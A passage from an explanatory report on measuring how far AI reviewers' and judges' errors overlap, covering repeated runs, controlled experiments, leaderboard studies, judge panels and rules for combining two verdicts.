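All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The systems may all be bad at noticing missing text. But he had no human reviewers for comparison, so these omissions might be hard for people to notice too. Some might not be real errors, because he did not check all 100 by hand. The journal could settle both questions by asking people to review the same papers and having an expert recheck the omissions.

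The number seven also depends on how he chose the errors. His first set was too easy for the models, so he made harder errors, partly by deleting text. He does not know how common such errors are in real papers.

Chen and May (2014) found in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution* that the mix of errors can even reverse a conclusion. They insert faults into two particular programs, record the inputs on which each fault causes a failure, and calculate how often both programs would fail together. They tried this on a set of faults from a programming competition. As they removed faults and the programs became more reliable, the benefit of a second program fell further short of what independence would give if they removed the largest faults first, but came closer to it if they removed the smallest first. It is therefore safer to report the overlap for each type of error separately,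 and to combine the types only if you know how common each one is.

The way you select reviewers can create overlap too. Suppose A and B have both passed a qualifying test that covers half of all errors, and neither ever misses an error in that half. If each misses 10% of errors overall, each must miss 20% of the second half. Even if they fail independently in that second half, both will miss the same 4% of it, or 2% of all errors. That is twice the 1% you would expect if they failed independently across all errors. Chen and May derive this result for two programs that have passed the same tests, and suggest testing each program differently.

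### Repeating each review

An AI model can miss an error on one run and catch it on the next, so the journal should have each model review each copy several times, always in a new session and without seeing earlier verdicts. It can then compare how much A's mistakes overlap with B's to how much A's mistakes overlap from one run to the next.

Call the phi between two runs of the same model phi(A, A) or phi(B, B), and the phi between a run of A and a run of B phi(A, B). If the runs are separate, then

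correlation between difficulty functions = phi(A, B) / √(phi(A, A) × phi(B, B))

The formula removes the effect of random slips and shows whether A and B tend to miss the same errors. A value of 1 means their weaknesses have the same pattern. If their miss rates are also equal, adding B is no better than running A again.

The table shows why phi(A, B) alone can't answer this. Both pairs have a phi of 0.4, and every model misses 10% of errors.

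| | Erratic models | Consistent models |
|---|---|---|
| Phi between A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Phi between two runs of one model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correlation between difficulty functions | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Share of A's misses that a rerun of A catches | 45% | 9% |
| Share of A's misses that B catches | 54% | 54% |

B catches half of A's misses in both cases. For the erratic models, a rerun of A would do almost as well, since A and B have nearly the same weaknesses and many of their misses are slips. For the consistent models, a rerun of A would be a waste of money.

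Litvak ran each language model three times. The reruns caught nothing new, but pooling different models raised the total to 91. This suggests his models were more like the consistent pair, although he notes that he did not vary the setting that controls how random their answers are.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI in the German public sector, ran a judging model ten times on the same answers. Scores varied two to four times as much across three different judges as across the repeated runs of one judge. But some of that variation exists because certain judges give every answer a higher score. On one measure, for example, two judges averaged 0.898 and 0.823. Judges that differ in this way can still misjudge exactly the same answers.

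*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates two kinds of difference between judges. In a test where AI judges decided whether answers were safe, 43.8% of the variation came from differences between judges that held across all answers, and 16.7% came from judges differing over particular answers. The 16.7% is more relevant to someone looking for a second reviewer with different weaknesses.

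Five runs on 420 errors still provide evidence about only 420 errors, so a confidence interval has to group the runs by error. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) warns that treating repeated gradings of one answer as independent understates the uncertainty.

People usually remember the errors they have seen, so they can't repeat a review in the same way. Instead, you can train several people alike and use the overlap between two of them as the comparison, as in the railway experiment.

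### Changing one thing at a time

The journal can now look for the cause by changing one feature of B and leaving the rest alone.

| Change to B | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| No change, just another run | Chance |
| Give B the papers that each article cites | Missing information |
| Let B run code to check calculations | Method |
| Replace B with a model from another developer | Training and design |
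| Show B the verdicts of A | Influence |

You can measure each effect by taking the errors that A and B both missed, counting how many B catches with the change, and subtracting how many it catches on a plain rerun. The subtraction is needed because B missed some of these errors by bad luck and would catch them on a second attempt anyway. If B catches 10% of them on a plain rerun and 45% with the cited papers, the papers account for 35 percentage points.

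The journal should also run the conditions in random order over the same few days. Some model names refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, as Litvak notes, so a condition tested a month later might involve a different model. The journal should assign people to methods at random, because otherwise the best reviewers may all end up using the same one. Each person should also get the items in a different random order.

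Zubeldia and colleagues made several comparisons of this kind, and some effects were large. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2.4% of the mathematical errors when given a one-sentence request to review an astrophysics paper, and 45.2% when given detailed instructions. With the short request, it missed mathematical errors mostly because it didn't check for them, rather than because it couldn't spot them. The detailed instructions made hardly any difference to GPT-5.5, which caught 60.5% of all the errors without them and 61.3% with them.

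They also let the model run code and look things up, while keeping the model and instructions the same. In astrophysics, this raised Claude Opus 4.7's catch rate from 79.1% to 91.1% for numerical errors and from 55.0% to 71.4% for mathematical errors. These figures are considerably uncertain, with margins of around 15 percentage points on the mathematical ones.

The systems seem to have missed many citation errors because they lacked information. The team's own system, Skepthical, was the only one required to retrieve and read the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, it caught 53.3% and had no advantage over the other systems. This pattern is consistent with retrieval supplying knowledge that the models lack. But Skepthical also combines models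 from three companies, so retrieval was not the only difference.

Sometimes a plausible cause turns out to be wrong. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 errors, including false claims about the direction of a trend. Neither model caught any of the false trend claims when it could read only the text. Missing information was a plausible cause, since a figure might show the real trend, but both models still caught none when given the figures, and adding figures made detection worse overall.

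These comparisons report catch rates, which do not show whether the improved reviewer catches errors that the other misses. A change could raise B's catch rate from 80% to 90% by helping only with errors that A already catches. The experiment therefore has to record each reviewer's result for each error and compare how many of A's misses B catches before and after the change.

### Changing several things at once

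Changing one factor at a time can hide effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, retrieving the cited papers helped in one field but not in the other. A factorial experiment tests every combination, so it can reveal these effects and show which factor matters most on average.

Nogueira and colleagues used this design for the AI-written programs whose overlap they measured with the hypergeometric z. For each of 224 problems, they had twelve models write five programs in each combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. This produced 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total. They discarded the 40.8% that failed three basic tests.

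They then simulated votes among three or five programs and measured how much of the possible benefit each vote achieved, meaning the improvement over the average single program that voting would bring if the programs failed independently. Single programs solved 88% of problems completely and votes of five solved 91%. With independent failures, votes of five would have solved about 95%. Votes of five achieved 0.44 of the possible benefit, and votes of three achieved 0.43.

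The next table shows the share of the possible benefit that voting achieved when the programs had one factor in common and when they differed in it.

| Factor | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

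The choice of model matters most, and the prompt barely matters. Instructions had a large effect on Gemini's reviews, but those instructions told Gemini what to check, while the prompts here only asked the models to reason step by step or to be unconventional.

Nogueira and colleagues also show how a factorial experiment can mislead. Voting among programs by different models achieved a larger share of the possible benefit, a measure that allows for the quality of the programs. Yet votes among three programs by the same model were right more often (92% compared with 90%), but strong models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the same-model groups.

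Even so, "model" covers several possible causes. Two models may differ in training data, size, architecture and fine-tuning, and replacing one with the other changes all of these together. To separate them, you would need models that differ in only one respect, such as two copies of a model with different fine-tuning.

The experiment also doesn't explain why programs by different models achieve less than half of the possible benefit. The researchers looked for reasons in about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. In another, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none, so the slow method looks more like a weakness of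 certain models than a difficulty that no model could avoid.

### Choosing items on which the reviewers should differ

Good reviewers agree on most ordinary items, so a random sample may contain few that reveal how they differ. Looking for items you expect them to disagree on can be more efficient.

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this with models that recognise handwritten digits. They started with random dots and gradually altered the image until one model was confident that it showed a 7 and another was confident that it showed a 3. At least one model must be wrong whatever the right answer is, so the search needs no answer key, and people have to judge only the finished image. The team made such images for every pair of nine models, then showed 720 of them to 30 people along with 100 ordinary digits.

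In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) used a related method to compare two formulas for scoring an image's visual quality. They altered a picture to change one formula's score as much as possible while keeping the other's score the same. If people could easily see a difference in quality, the formula with the constant score had failed.

The same idea can help show whether joint misses happen because the errors are hard or because the models lack information. If the journal suspects that A and B miss citation errors because they haven't read the cited papers, it can plant pairs of errors, one about a famous paper and one about an obscure paper. The two errors in each pair should be equally hard for people who have access to the papers. A and B should then miss both kinds equally often if difficulty is the whole explanation, and miss the errors about obscure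 papers more often if they lack information.

Items on which two reviewers disagree can't show how often they fail together, because only one of them is wrong on each item. The correlated pair from the first table disagree on 108 of the 1,000 errors. On those 108, they have no joint misses and a phi of −1, although their phi over all 1,000 errors is 0.4. Choosing items by *predicted* disagreement may include some joint misses, but usually still too few.

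In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, for example, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models, which score other models' answers during training. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they chose the ten answer comparisons on which the two disagreed most and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The reward models agreed with the judge between 24.9% and 91.6% of the time.

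Those figures are useful for ranking the models but are a poor guide to their general accuracy. They average 49.9%, and they would average about 50% even if all ten models were excellent, because whenever one model in a disputed comparison is right, the other is wrong. The rankings may not apply to ordinary items either. The model that came last did much better on a standard benchmark. In a similar reversal, Golan and colleagues found that the model that best predicted people's judgements over all the images did worse than several others on ordinary digits.

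Wang and Simoncelli therefore describe their method as a complement to broad sampling. You can combine the two by giving every item some chance of selection, giving disputed items a higher chance, and weighting each result by the inverse of that item's chance. *Active Testing* (2021) explains how such weights correct the bias from choosing some items more often. In experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), weighting reduced the bias in estimates from selectively chosen items to almost zero.

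Suppose the journal expects A and B to disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 items. It checks a random half of those 1,000 and finds one joint failure. It also checks a random 450 (5%) of the other 9,000 and finds nine. Each joint failure in the first group represents two in the full set, and each in the second represents 20. The estimate is 1 × 2 + 9 × 20 = 182 joint failures, or 1.8% of all items. Without weights, the rate would be 10 out of 950, or 1.1%. If the journal had checked only the items on which it expected disagreement, weighting could not have recovered the joint failures among the other 9,000.

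## How alike are the mistakes of different AI models?

Models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, and often give the same wrong answer when they do. The phi between their errors is usually between about 0.25 and 0.5, well below the value for two runs of one model. It is less clear how much of this comes from questions that are hard for every model and how much from shared blind spots.

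### When both models are wrong

The largest comparison is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

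On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

These figures show how many joint failures would go unnoticed, because when two models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to warn of the error. They don't show how often two models are wrong together, so they are not a substitute for phi.

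But some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would produce. Suppose one option attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models with nothing else in common would then choose the same wrong option on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong, which is almost the HELM figure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that failing models chose the same wrong option even more often, 87% of the time, and also points to attractive wrong options as an explanation.

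Kim and colleagues then looked for features that make two models more likely to agree on their errors. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed about 5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while sharing a company added only 2.2.

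A company's name can also be a poor guide to where a model came from. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with a person's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the overlap, because every model's error is measured against the same human rating.

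### A measure that distinguishes wrong answers

Goel and colleagues combined both kinds of overlap, failing on the same questions and giving the same wrong answers, in a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Like kappa, it is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, you multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. You then average these sums over all questions. Because this method uses probabilities, a model leaning 51% to 49% towards one option counts as nearly the same as one leaning 49% to 51%, even though they would choose different answers.

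Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If they are right with probabilities a and b and each question has k options, then

chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one option. Both are right on 58% of questions and both are wrong on 18%. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 52%. If they give the same wrong answer on two-thirds of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 58% + 12% = 70% of questions, and CAPA is (0.70 - 0.52) / (1 - 0.52) = 0.375. CAPA would be 0.5 if their wrong answers always matched and 0.125 if they never did, while phi is 0.43 in all three cases.

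CAPA has the same weakness as the 33% baseline on HELM, because it treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen. It also doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. They warn that if this trend continues, models will increasingly make the same mistakes as people come to rely on them to check other models.

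But overlap can rise with accuracy even if models do not become more alike. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, because the questions are too hard or the answer key is wrong, and models fail independently on the rest. If two models are each right 60% of the time, their phi is 0.08. If both improve to 90%, these questions make up half of each model's errors, and phi rises to 0.47.

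Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) are less doubtful in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards as the HELM and Hugging Face comparison, which Garg also co-wrote. Using a method from educational testing, they estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and from these predicted how likely each model was to be right. They then measured the correlation between models that these predictions didn't account for. Much of the overlap disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

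This evidence favours difficulty as the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. A blind spot that all the models share therefore counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by first analysing only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common but seemed almost uncorrelated. As Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the added models got some of the "hard" questions right.

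On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than their subject strengths, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the overlap in errors is real. They could not tell whether this was also true for HELM, which has less variety. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty and ability can account for any pattern of joint failures, so it is impossible to determine from the data alone how much of the overlap to attribute to difficulty.

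### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Many developers have several models judge an answer and take the majority verdict, hoping that mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset on whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the most common label served as the right answer.

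The mean phi between judges was 0.391. To express this as an effective number of reviewers, Kohli used a formula that survey statisticians apply to people sampled from the same household or town. Suppose n judges have the same error rate and every pair has the same phi. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from item to item, and its variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × phi) / n, where v is the variance of one judge's record. For m independent judges, it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives

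effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × mean phi) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

If the mean phi stays at 0.391, the effective number of judges can't exceed 1 / 0.391 = 2.56, however many you add. With two judges, it is 1.44.

Kohli also simulated nine judges that made errors independently, each with the same error rate as its real counterpart, matched separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A majority vote of the simulated judges would be right about 94% of the time, but the real panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the real panel was unanimous, 9.1% of its verdicts were wrong.

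Rewording the instructions hardly changed phi, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Results were similar on SNLI, which is the same kind of task, on AlphaNLI, where the task is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and on RewardBench, where it is to choose the better of two answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
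| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Panel accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli concludes that someone who pays for nine opinions gets about two, and that a panel is no better than its best member.

### How well does that conclusion hold up?

The judges clearly share errors, but several of the figures make panels look worse than they are. One reason is that the answer key counts the most common human label as correct even when people were closely divided. When 49 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine models that all choose the second have hardly made a mistake. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer.

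However, the key can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67, which corresponds to a phi of about 0.30. On RewardBench, which doesn't use a vote among people as its key, phi was 0.44.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of a 32-judge panel with the full spread of human labels, rather than with a majority key, on the same three language tasks. By this standard, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people. When scored against a single right answer, it was worth about two, as in Kohli's study. A third measure, which counts how many different ways the judges depart from the human labels, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The figure of "two votes" therefore describes only one property of a panel.

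The 94% is also a doubtful target. Within each group of items, each simulated judge is equally likely to be right on every item with the same correct label. Nine votes can therefore give a reliable verdict even on an item where people split almost evenly. Real judges are unlikely to manage this, however independent they are, so better-chosen judges would probably recover much less than the 22 points between 72% and 94%.

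Human disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of disagreement instead of three. But human disagreement doesn't capture items that are hard only for language models.

The comparison with the best judge has a different problem, because Kohli picked that judge using the same items it was scored on. With 1,000 items, each judge's accuracy on MNLI has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the highest of nine scores is probably too high by a point or so. This can't explain the 6.5-point lead on SNLI, but it could explain part of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI. The best judge was also Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, so you would need labelled items from your own task to know which to choose.

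A team without such items should compare the panel with an average judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 points.

A panel with a low effective number can still beat its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions. Their mean phi was 0.36 and their effective number was about 2.6, yet the panel beat every one of them. The formula for the effective number doesn't include the judges' accuracy. Among the four datasets in the table of Kohli's results, RewardBench has the lowest effective number but the highest panel accuracy.

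### Newer models

The leaderboard studies tested models of the Llama 3 generation, and the newest models in Kohli's panel are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested later, much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and their errors overlapped about as much as those of the earlier models.

The table gives the mean phi for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. The figures from Gorbett and colleagues are for 15 models with downloadable weights. They come from simple classifiers that use each model's internal activity, rather than the text it produces, to predict whether it treats a claim as true.

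| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Choosing a model from another family lowers phi in every row, but sometimes only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike at 0.60.

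A different model is still a much better second reviewer than another run of the same model. Chen found a phi of 0.80 between runs of a single model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If every run and model is wrong on 20% of questions, a rerun would correctly answer 16% of the questions the first run got wrong, and a different model would correctly answer 46%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found higher correlations, between 0.94 and 0.97, among repeated judgements by Qwen3 models. Using five votes from the smallest of these models instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

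Question format affects how much the models' mistakes overlap. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first as multiple choice and then without the options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them, all the models missed the same 10. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it, which hides some of the gaps in knowledge that models share. The leaderboard studies used multiple-choice questions, so they may understate how often models fail together when they write their own answers.

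All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics questions. Some of these failures may be due to faults in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which had experts re-grade physics benchmarks, separates models' real errors from correct answers the grader rejected and from faulty questions or reference solutions.

Models also share errors that faulty answer keys don't explain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to be wrong about the same quantities in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Repeated estimates by one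 model varied almost independently around that model's average for the question, so averaging them would reduce the random variation but leave the shared error.

### Using one model to grade another

A judge without an answer key can reject a wrong answer only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The table shows how this scoring affects three models when the judge is right 70% of the time. In each case, the phi coefficient between the judge's errors and the model's is about 0.43, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer two-thirds of the time.

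| | Weaker model | Equal model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 45% | 58% | 64% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 16.7% | 12% | 9.3% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 61.7% | 70% | 73.3% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 27% | 17% | 13% |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the better one, so its scores show a gap of about 12 points when the real gap is 30. Its overall score for the equal model happens to be exactly right, but 17% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A judge can therefore get the average right and still filter individual answers poorly.

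Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend using known answers to calibrate the error rates for each pair of judge and model.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, as measured by CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The correlation averaged 0.84, but fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

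Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge can produce such scores without preferring similar models, if it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Some leaderboards exclude the judge from the models it grades, but this does not prevent the problem, because other models may make the same mistakes.

A more capable judge may not help much if it makes the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the errors that Jev, a cheap grading model, made with the most confidence. Three newer language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items. They would have matched it about half the time if their errors were independent of Jev's. The same vendors' more expensive models also repeated these errors.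 Some of these may be differences in grading convention rather than errors, because Jev and the language models gave lower marks than people did on most of the rating tasks.

Shared mistakes also limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the smaller models that taught them. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%. The larger model gained more when the two models' original mistakes were less alike, as expected if a teacher can correct only mistakes it doesn't share. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so much of the pattern reflects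 how much better the teacher was to begin with.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a model from a different family to check another gains very little. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families seemed slightly worse. The drop in phi was too small to matter much. Across all pairs and datasets, the joint miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on family names.

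They also propose a check that needs no answer key. You ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. It can't detect the rest, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent.

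## How should two verdicts be combined?

The simplest ways to combine two reviewers' verdicts are to act if either reviewer flags an item, or to act only if both do. Fanshawe and colleagues note that in medicine these rules are called "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". A team can also send disagreements to a third judge, or use the two verdicts to estimate the probability of an error and act if it is high enough.

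This comparison of the rules uses the correlated pair from the first table and adds false alarms. A and B each miss 10% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound items. Phi is 0.4 among the errors and 0.4 among the sound items.

### Acting on either flag, or only on both

The formula that gave this pair's joint miss rate of 4.6% also gives its joint false-alarm rate:

sound items both flag = 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.15%

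If a team acts when either reviewer flags an item, it misses only the 4.6% of errors that both reviewers miss but raises false alarms on 5% + 5% − 2.15% = 7.85% of sound items. If it acts only when both flag an item, it misses 10% + 10% − 4.6% = 15.4% of errors and raises false alarms on 2.15% of sound items.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Misses if independent | False alarms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
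| Follow A alone | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Act if either flags | 4.6% | 7.9% | 1% | 9.8% |
| Act if both flag | 15.4% | 2.2% | 19% | 0.3% |

Overlap moves both rules closer to the results of a single reviewer. If phi were 1, all three rows would be the same.

The effect can be large with real tests. *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short thigh bone and a short upper-arm bone. Each sign detects about a third of cases. If the signs were independent, at least one would appear in 58.2% of cases and both in 12.3%. The estimates that allow for overlap are 40.7% and 28.3%. In a second example, a symptom score and a rapid test for strep throat overlapped only weakly, and allowing for this lowered the catch rate of the "either" rule from 96.8% to 95.6%.

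Some limits hold however much the two reviewers' flags overlap. As *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* explains, if you act on either flag, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the reviewers' false-alarm rates, which is 10% here. If you require both flags, the catch rate can't fall below the sum of their catch rates minus 100%, so this pair would still catch at least 80% of errors.

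### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose the pair reviews 10,000 items, of which 1,000 contain errors. Acting on either flag misses 46 errors and raises about 707 false alarms. Requiring both flags misses 154 errors and raises about 194 false alarms. The "either" rule therefore catches 108 more errors but raises 513 more false alarms, or 4.75 for each extra error caught. It is the better choice if a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

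This break-even point depends on how common errors are. If only 1% of the items contained errors, each extra error caught would come with about 52 false alarms, so the same two reviewers might need a different rule for another batch.

Following A alone misses 100 errors and raises 450 false alarms, exactly halfway between the two rules. For two equally good reviewers, at least one of the rules is therefore always as good as a single reviewer, before counting the second reviewer's pay. Fanshawe and colleagues describe how to get results between those of the two rules by acting on a random share of the disagreements, but two patients with identical test results can then get different diagnoses.

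B's workload also depends on the rule. Under the "either" rule, B has to review only the 8,650 items that A passed, and under the "both" rule, only the 1,350 that A flagged. But if B sees only the flagged items, the team will never learn which of A's misses B would have caught.

### Sending disagreements to a third judge

A and B disagree on 621 of the 10,000 items. Of these 621, 108 contain errors and 513 are sound. A third judge who settled every disagreement correctly would leave only 46 misses and 194 false alarms, matching the better of the two rules on each measure.

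The judge never sees those 46 errors, because both reviewers passed them. Arbitration therefore can't catch more errors than acting on every flag from either reviewer, however good the judge is, but it can remove false alarms.

Disputed items tend to be hard, so a real judge will probably do worse on them than on ordinary items. If the judge gets a third of them wrong, the team ends up with 82 misses and about 365 false alarms. Even if the judge worked for free, this would beat both simpler rules only when a miss is between 2.4 and 9.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. Outside that range, one of the simpler rules would do less harm. A judge who gets half the disputed items wrong gives the team the same results as A alone.

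Items on which the reviewers disagree are still a good use of a third judge's time. About 17% of them contain errors, compared with 0.55% of the items that both reviewers passed, so the judge finds about thirty times as many errors per item. But to estimate how many errors remain, the team also needs to check a random sample of the passed items. Hudak and colleagues mention medical studies with the same gap, in which patients get the definitive test only if the first two tests disagree.

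### Treating verdicts as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an error after each combination of verdicts. It is easiest to use with odds. If 10% of items contain errors, the odds of an error are 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the item contains an error divided by the probability of seeing it if the item is sound.

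A flags 90% of errors and 5% of sound items, so a flag from A multiplies the odds of an error by 90 / 5 = 18. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

B is more likely than usual to flag something A has flagged, whether or not A was right. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern. B flags 84.6 / 90 = 94% of the errors A caught and 2.15 / 5 = 43% of A's false alarms, so B's flag multiplies the odds by 94 / 43 = 2.2, and the two flags together multiply them by about 39. If B were independent of A, its flag would multiply the odds by another 18, for a total of 324.

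| Verdicts | Share of errors | Share of sound items | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an error | Same, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 84.6% | 2.15% | 39 | 81% | 97% |
| One flags | 10.8% | 5.7% | 1.9 | 17% | 17% |
| Neither flags | 4.6% | 92.15% | 0.05 | 0.55% | 0.12% |

A team that assumed independence would expect 1 in 37 of the items both reviewers flag to be sound, when the true figure is almost 1 in 5. It would also underestimate the errors among passed items by a factor of more than four. One clean verdict lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 1.2%, and a second only halves that remaining chance.

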